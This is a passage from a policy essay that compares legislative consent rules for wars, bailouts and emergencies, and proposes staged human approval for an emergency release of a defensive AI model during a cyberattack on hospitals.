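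*Time runs from the president's request, or from the attacks in 2001.*

A two-thirds rule would have allowed the wars in Vietnam and Iraq, which many of their supporters came to regret, but blocked the war to free Kuwait, which Iraq had invaded five months earlier. Requiring a majority of each party would have blocked the Iraq authorisation, which House Democrats opposed by 126 to 81, as well as the Kuwait one. A unanimity rule would have blocked all five wars, including the war on Japan.

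Legislators might have voted differently under another rule. If the first President Bush had needed a two-thirds vote in 1991, he might have offered sceptics more time for sanctions to work. Or he might have gone to war anyway, since he said he didn't need Congress's permission.

The largest and fastest majorities came when legislators believed that someone had attacked Americans. That is roughly what supporters of consent rules predict, but in 1964 the belief was partly false. The Senate Historical Office's *Chairman J. William Fulbright and the 1964 Tonkin Gulf Resolution* (2023) describes how President Johnson asked for authority to use force after reports of two attacks on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin, off North Vietnam. Hours after reporting the second attack, the commander on the scene cabled that many of the reported torpedoes "appear doubtful" and suggested a full evaluation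 before any further action. The administration didn't tell Congress about these doubts. It had drafted the resolution months earlier so that it would be ready when the timing was right.

Senators limited their debate to three hours. Wayne Morse, who had a tip from a Pentagon officer, asked whether covert American operations might have provoked North Vietnam, and the defense secretary said no. Most of Morse's colleagues trusted the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, J. William Fulbright, who trusted Johnson. "I did whatever Bill Fulbright said I should do," one senator recalled. No voting threshold short of unanimity could have corrected this shared error, but the senators might have corrected it if they had seen the commander's second cable.

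More time didn't prevent the mistake over Iraq. Congress debated for three weeks in 2002 before authorizing force, but the chemical and biological stockpiles that the administration described did not exist. Only a handful of senators reportedly read the full classified intelligence estimate.

The 2001 authorisation had a different flaw. Congress passed it in response to a real threat and aimed it at those responsible for the September 11 attacks and their protectors, but set no end date. Over the next two decades, its scope grew without another vote as later presidents used it against groups that didn't exist in 2001.

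### Starting and stopping the war on Iran

President Trump began the war on Iran on February 28, 2026, without asking Congress. American and Israeli officials called the strikes self-defence against Iran's nuclear and missile programmes, though the administration's stated reasons changed. Whether the strikes meet the test for a responsive deployment depends mainly on the disputed questions of whether the threat was growing and whether further diplomacy would have been enough.

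Five days into the war with Iran, the Senate held its first vote on a resolution to make Trump seek approval for further action (Schapitl and Grisales, 2026, *A split Senate votes against measure to constrain Trump's authorities in Iran*). The resolution failed by 47 to 53 (NOTUS, *Senate Republicans Block Effort to Curb Trump’s War Powers on Iran*). Even if all 53 opponents had been willing to authorise the war, a two-thirds requirement would have left Trump 14 votes short. Some might not have been willing. Lisa Murkowski, who voted against the resolution, insisted that Congress still had a role.

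A supporter of the strikes could reply that a public vote beforehand would have warned Iran. That is a serious objection to requiring consent for surprise attacks, but it applies to few AI releases, since defenders usually want everyone to know that a fix is available.

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 is meant to limit a president to 60 days of fighting without Congress's approval, plus up to 30 more for a safe withdrawal. When the 60 days ran out in the Iran conflict, the Senate rejected another attempt to end the war by 47 to 50, as Bloomberg Government's *Senate Rejects War Powers Bid as Iran Conflict Hits 60 Days* (2026) reported. The deadline didn't end the war, even though Congress had never authorised it.

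After the House approved a resolution against the Iran war, the Senate passed it on June 23 by 50 votes to 48, with two Republicans absent. The resolution doesn't go to the president and lacks the full force of law. Trump would almost certainly have vetoed a binding one, according to the Associated Press' *Trump’s Iran war provoked the Senate* (2026). In 2020, both chambers passed a binding resolution to restrict military action against Iran. Trump vetoed it, and the Senate failed to override the veto, with 49 votes in favor and 44 against.

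Later attempts in 2026 failed 49 to 50 in September and 48 to 51 on November 19, according to IANS's *US Senate rejects Iran war-powers bid in first vote since midterms* (2026). By then Congress had voted on the war 21 times, and voters had punished the president's party in the midterms partly because of the war (Xinhua's *U.S. Senate Republicans block war powers resolution seeking to end Iran war* (2026)).

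Trump could therefore start the war alone, but Congress would have needed 67 senators and 290 representatives to end it by law against his will, if every member voted. If the war had needed regular renewal by Congress, Trump would have had to win the votes to continue it.

### The Security Council

The UN Charter already has different rules for wars a state is forced into and wars it chooses. A state under armed attack may defend itself immediately but must report to the Security Council. Other uses of force against a state generally need the Council's approval, which takes nine of its 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. But a government that wants to fight is the first to judge whether it is acting in self-defence.

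| Crisis | What the Council did | Time taken | Would two thirds without vetoes have changed the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait, 1990 | Authorised force, 12–2 with one abstention | 119 days from the invasion | No |
| Rwanda, 1994 | Cut its peacekeeping force unanimously, then voted to enlarge it | 14 and 40 days from the start of the genocide | No |
| Iraq, 2003 | Held no vote, because the sponsors withdrew their draft | 21 days from draft to withdrawal | Probably not |
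| Syria, February 2012 | Rejected a draft that had 13 votes, because Russia and China vetoed it | About 11 months from the first protests | Yes |

The Council condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait the same day and imposed sanctions four days later. It authorised force only after nearly four months, and gave Iraq another 47 days to leave. Some of that delay was useful, because governments needed time to try sanctions and move troops. The Council's rule allowed a fairly quick response, although Kuwaitis lived under occupation in the meantime.

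Rwanda is the worst false refusal of the four, and no veto caused it. Two weeks into a genocide that killed at least half a million people, the Council voted to cut the UN force from about 2,500 troops to 270. In May it reversed course and approved 5,500, but governments were so slow to send them that the force still had only about 550 in late July, after most of the killing had ended. A lower threshold would not have changed this, because the members lacked the will to act. One of those members was the Rwandan government, which held a temporary seat.

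In 2003, the United States, Britain and Spain withdrew a draft UN Security Council resolution on Iraq because France had promised a veto and they probably lacked the nine votes needed to pass it. The invasion began three days later. The Council's reluctance looks right in hindsight, since inspectors never found the alleged weapons of mass destruction, but it couldn't stop countries that were ready to fight without its approval.

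Russia has vetoed more than a dozen draft Security Council resolutions on Syria, often together with China. A 2012 draft condemned violence and backed an Arab League plan for a political transition but didn't authorise force, so adopting it might not have shortened the war. Outside powers, including Russia and the United States, later fought in Syria without the Council's authorisation.

The UN has a way around a deadlocked Security Council. Under a 1950 resolution, the General Assembly can meet within 24 hours and recommend action by a two-thirds vote. It used this procedure in March 2022, voting 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, but Russia stayed. A second body can get past a veto quickly, but it can't force a state to comply if it can only make recommendations.

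### Whether parliamentary approval makes wars rarer

Famous war votes are a poor sample because presidents tend to ask for votes they expect to win. A list of votes therefore leaves out wars that leaders gave up because they expected to lose the vote. In 1954, congressional leaders told the Eisenhower administration that they wouldn't support intervening in Vietnam without allies. Britain refused to join, and the United States did not intervene at that time. In August 2013, the British House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against military action in Syria. President Obama then asked Congress to approve American strikes, but neither chamber held a final vote, and Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons.

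Statistical studies can include some of these missing cases. William Howell and Jon Pevehouse found in 2005 that American presidents since the Second World War had begun major military operations less often when the opposing party was strong in Congress. They found no such effect for small operations. That suggests presidents anticipate resistance, even without a formal consent rule.

Comparisons between countries are less conclusive. Sandra Dieterich, Hartwig Hummel and Stefan Marschall compared European democracies' roles in the 2003 Iraq war and found that those whose parliaments had stronger war powers tended to participate less. Wolfgang Wagner later examined interventions from Kosovo to the campaign against Islamic State and found little sign of a general effect. The Iraq war may have been unusual because so many European voters opposed it, and a parliament with a veto will rarely stop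 a war that its majority supports.

Even a simple majority rule can block a motion that gets more votes for than against. On March 1, 2003, Turkey's parliament voted 264 to 250 in favor of letting American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil. The motion failed because 19 members abstained and it needed 267 votes, a majority of those present. The United States had to drop its plan for a northern front, but the war still began on schedule.

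Hindsight also distorts these judgements, because a war that ends badly looks obviously wrong afterwards even if the evidence was mixed when people voted. It is fairer to judge a vote by what voters knew or could have found out. The 1964 vote still looks bad by that standard, because the commander had doubted the second attack before Congress met. Morse also predicted the regret in the debate and called the resolution "a historic mistake" before the vote, according to the National Archives' *Senate Roll Call Tally Sheet for Tonkin Gulf Resolution* (1964). Senators who opposed the Kuwait war look better by the same standard, since many of them expected far more casualties and wanted to give sanctions longer.

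### The 2008 bank rescue

The American bank rescue of 2008 was a decision about money, but legislators faced a threat that grew daily. On September 20, five days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the US Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to buy bad mortgage assets from banks. The proposal was about three pages long and would have barred courts from reviewing how the Treasury used the money.

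The House rejected an expanded version by 205 to 228 on September 29, and the S&P 500 fell almost 9 percent that day. The Senate passed a revised bill by 74 to 25 on October 1. The House passed it by 263 to 171 on October 3, 13 days after the request.

The final House vote was 60.6 percent in favour, two votes more than a 60 percent threshold would have required but 27 short of two thirds. House Republicans opposed the bill by 108 to 91. If leaders had needed a broader coalition, they might have built it after another bad week in the markets, with more concessions. The version that passed already included unrelated tax breaks, including one for makers of children's wooden arrows.

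Congress used the two weeks to improve the plan. It added oversight and court review and divided the money into stages. The Treasury could use $250 billion immediately and another $100 billion if the president certified that it was needed. Congress kept a chance to block the remaining $350 billion. A defensive AI release could also be staged, starting with a small group.

But emergency authority is hard to confine to its original purpose. The Treasury had asked to buy mortgage assets, but within weeks it was buying shares in banks instead. In December, a bill to lend money to car companies failed in the Senate because the vote was 52 to 35 in favor, short of the 60 votes it needed. Eight days later, President George W. Bush lent the companies $17.4 billion from the bank rescue fund.

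### Emergency powers that expire

In *The Emergency Constitution*, Yale constitutional scholar Ackerman (2004) proposed a way to respond quickly to terrorist attacks without making emergency powers permanent. These powers include detaining suspects without the usual evidence. Under his *supermajoritarian escalator*, the number of votes needed to continue an emergency rises over time.

The executive could act alone for at most one week, or two if the legislature wasn't in session. After that, a simple majority could approve the emergency for two or three months. Extending it another two months would take 60 percent of the votes, the next two months 70 percent, and each two months after that 80 percent. If a vote fell short, the powers would end.

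In the 100-seat chamber where party A has 62 seats and party B has 38, party A could sustain an emergency alone for a little over four months if the first approval lasted two months. It would then need eight votes from party B to extend the emergency, and two months later it would need 18. A government couldn't reset the threshold by letting an emergency lapse and declaring another, because it would fall only gradually, on the same timetable.

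Ackerman expects several benefits from the rising threshold. Leaders who know they will soon need opposition votes will probably use their powers more carefully. Legislators who fear looking weak can support the emergency at first and oppose it after the panic has passed. And a government can't easily campaign as the country's saviour when its emergency depends on the other party's votes.

A government that needed those votes would also be tempted to hide its mistakes. Ackerman would therefore give opposition members a majority on the oversight committees, with immediate access to all documents, and require a public inquiry afterwards. Such a committee could have requested the second cable from the Gulf of Tonkin, but it would have needed more than two days to find it.

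South Africa and Germany have used parts of this design, with different defaults.

| | Who can start it | How it continues | What happens without a further vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ackerman's proposal | The executive, for one or two weeks | A majority, then 60, 70 and 80 percent | It ends |
| South Africa's state of emergency | The president, for up to 21 days | A majority of the National Assembly for up to three months, then 60 percent for each further extension | It ends |
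| Germany's state of defence | Two thirds of votes cast in the Bundestag, including a majority of its members, and the consent of the Bundesrat | No renewal needed | It continues |

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, and the Bundesrat, which represents the states, can end a state of defence by majority vote, but Ackerman objects that it otherwise continues indefinitely. If parliament can't meet in time to declare a state of defence, a joint committee of 48 members can do so by a two-thirds vote. If an armed attack has begun and nobody can decide at once, the constitution treats the state of defence as having started with the attack. Germany has never used these provisions, so their speed is untested.

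South Africa's constitutional rule for extending emergencies didn't govern the country's largest recent one. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, which let a minister extend it one month at a time. It lasted from March 2020 to April 2022. Under the constitutional procedure, a second extension would have needed 240 of the Assembly's 400 votes. The governing party had 230 and might well have found ten more, but the statute didn't require them. An emergency route for AI would need to be the only one available, so that its consent requirements couldn't be avoided by using a looser law.

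The votes on Iran show how much difference Ackerman's proposal could make, although he didn't design it for foreign wars. If the 53 senators who refused to restrict Trump in March had voted to authorise the war, and the House had agreed, the authority would have lasted until early May or early June. Extending it would then have required 60 votes in the Senate. No vote in 2026 suggests that the administration had that many.

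### Whether legislatures defer anyway

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American legal scholars, argue that such rules rest on a mistaken view of crises. Legislators lack the executive's secret information and can't act as fast, and the public wants something done, so legislators hand over the power the executive asks for, whatever the constitution says about voting. Posner and Vermeule see this pattern after September 11 and in the 2008 financial rescue, when Congress protested briefly and then delegated enormous authority. They expect elections and public opinion to restrain presidents better than legal procedures do.

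The Vietnam War suggests that requiring a supermajority to renew emergency powers may not end them. In March 1966, more than 18 months after Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, the Senate voted 92 to 5 to set aside Senator Morse's attempt to repeal it. The president's authority to use force would have survived even if renewal had required 80 percent of the vote. Congress did repeal the resolution in 1971, but President Nixon did not withdraw, as Fortune (2026) notes, and Congress kept funding the war until American forces left in 1973.

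Ackerman answers that deference fades and that a high threshold gives power to the few who stop deferring first. Blocking an 80 percent majority takes only 88 of the House's 435 members. He cites an American Civil Liberties Union scorecard showing that 115 representatives in the 2001–2002 Congress sided with the group on at least 80 percent of the issues it counted.

The votes on the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded surveillance after September 11, fit Ackerman's prediction better than the Vietnam votes do. The House passed the act in October 2001 by 357 to 66, or 84 percent. Some of its powers were set to expire, and in December 2005 the House voted 251 to 174, or 59 percent, to renew them and make most of them permanent. A simple majority was enough to do this, but under Ackerman's thresholds the powers would have lapsed.

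Having emergency powers expire by default also protects against a president who won't give them up. In 2019, the Senate voted 59 to 41 to end the emergency that Trump had declared to build a border wall, and the House agreed. Trump vetoed the measure and the emergency continued. If the emergency had needed a vote of approval to continue, its 41 supporters in the Senate couldn't have extended it.

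If legislators defer at the height of a crisis, as Posner and Vermeule argue, a vote then will seldom block a needed response, which is a point in favour of consent rules. But the vote will also do little to screen out false claims of a threat, so catching them has to depend on evidence gathered afterwards and on later votes.

Other critics fear the emergency regime itself. In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) attacked talk of setting aside the ordinary constitution in emergencies. Ackerman concedes that officials with a new emergency procedure may use it for moderate crises. An emergency procedure for AI could be overused in the same way if every new software flaw counted as an attack.

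The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt found that about nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions and that at least 137 countries had a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014. To compare the provisions, they built an index of how easily an emergency can be declared and what powers the executive then gains.

In a 2022 study, Bjørnskov and Voigt used this index to examine deaths in natural disasters, accounting for each disaster's severity. More people died where the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency, and basic rights were damaged more where an emergency was easier to declare. Bjørnskov and Voigt hadn't expected the higher death tolls, and they think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power.

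The study is evidence against the assumption that an executive who can act without others' consent reliably responds better. It doesn't prove that strong emergency powers cause deaths, because countries that give their leaders such powers may also have worse hospitals or less honest officials, and no statistical adjustment captures all of that.

### A defensive release during a cyberattack

Suppose attackers are using an AI model to break into hospital networks through flaws nobody has fixed. A developer has an unreleased model that can find and fix them, but under the normal rule the developer needs 60 votes in a 100-seat chamber before anyone outside the company can use it. The release is responsive if the attacks are real and growing and no weaker tool would work.

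Even a legislature working as fast as it can would be too late to make the first decision in a fast-spreading cyberattack. If attackers have reached 50 hospitals and the number doubles every two days, they will have reached about 71 after one day, about 570 after a week, and about 4,500 after 13 days, the time Congress took in 2008. Real attacks eventually run out of targets, but some spread much faster, as NotPetya did when it crippled companies around the world within hours in 2017.

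**Who may start an emergency release.** The head of the national cybersecurity agency could confirm the attack, and an independent technical reviewer could confirm that the model would help and that its safeguards work. Both would have to agree, because if one official decided alone, a single false report would be enough to trigger a release. The developer would also have to agree, since it has to run the model, but it shouldn't certify the attack. It could have a release prepared and be waiting for an incident to justify it, much as the Johnson administration had drafted a resolution before the Gulf of Tonkin incident.

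Two approvals could take only hours if the people involved have practised and have already tested the model. They would have to send the chamber the evidence of the attack within 24 hours, including anything that casts doubt on it. A committee with an opposition majority should be able to question the reviewer directly.

**The approval should be narrow.** It should name the organisations that get access, the systems they may work on and the functions they may use. Here, the organisations would be the hospitals, their software suppliers and a few security firms. They would use the model through the developer's servers, with every use logged. The experience of 2008 suggests that the approval should also state what it doesn't cover, such as offensive operations against the attackers or sales to other industries.

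Access would end after seven days unless the chamber approved it by simple majority. Approved access would end after 60 days unless the chamber renewed it. Ackerman would allow the executive two weeks if the legislature were away, but members could meet remotely to vote.

Copying Ackerman's rising percentages for renewal votes would be a mistake here. His thresholds go up because he expects panic to fade and because detention does more harm the longer it lasts. But a cyberattack may get worse in its fifth month, and repairing hospitals doesn't become more harmful with time. If the threshold rose to 80 percent, 21 members could end the defence while the attack continued, perhaps in return for something unrelated.

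A threshold that rises with the breadth of the release would make more sense. A simple majority could renew the same narrow access, but adding a new industry or a more dangerous function would take the normal 60 votes. After six months, even renewing the narrow access would take 60 votes, because everyone would have had time to study how the model behaved and an emergency would be a weak reason to avoid the normal rule.

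| Stage | Who must agree | What they can approve |
|---|---|---|
| First 7 days | Agency head, independent reviewer and developer | Named defenders, repair work only |
| Next 60 days, renewable up to six months | Simple majority of the chamber | The same access |
| Any wider access | 60 of 100 members | New users or functions |
| After six months | 60 of 100 members | Any continued access |

*The developer's agreement remains necessary throughout. The periods and votes are a proposal for this example.*

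In the chamber where party A has 62 members, this rule wouldn't require any votes from party B. A country that wanted consent from both parties could require some votes from each at the six-month stage, when delay would do less harm. Until then, party B's main protection would be its majority on the oversight committee.

A quickly approved model that finds flaws in minutes may still achieve little if a hospital has nobody to test and install the fixes. When the WannaCry attack hit British hospitals and many other organisations in May 2017, Microsoft had published a fix for most affected systems almost two months earlier, but many users hadn't installed it. The emergency plan would need to provide technicians as well as access to the model.

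An end date for access is useful only if someone can withdraw that access. With a closed model, the developer can cancel accounts within minutes and stop any agents that run on its servers, but it can't take back what users have already learned. A dishonest user could keep a list of unpatched flaws, a working exploit, or enough of the model's answers to help train another model. Narrow access and logging reduce these risks, and they matter more than the end date because they work before the damage is done.

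Some defenders can't use a model on somebody else's servers. Operators of power stations and water systems often keep their control networks off the internet, so the developer would have to bring a copy of the model to the site. The developer's staff could install it on locked hardware and remove it afterwards, but if someone stole a copy, the theft couldn't be undone. Each site should therefore need separate approval from the agency head and the reviewer. If more than a few sites need a copy, the normal 60 votes should probably be required too.

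The emergency route should exclude open release, even during a severe attack, because nobody can recall published weights. If publishing the weights is the best defence, the deciders need to agree on that under the ordinary consent rule before release.
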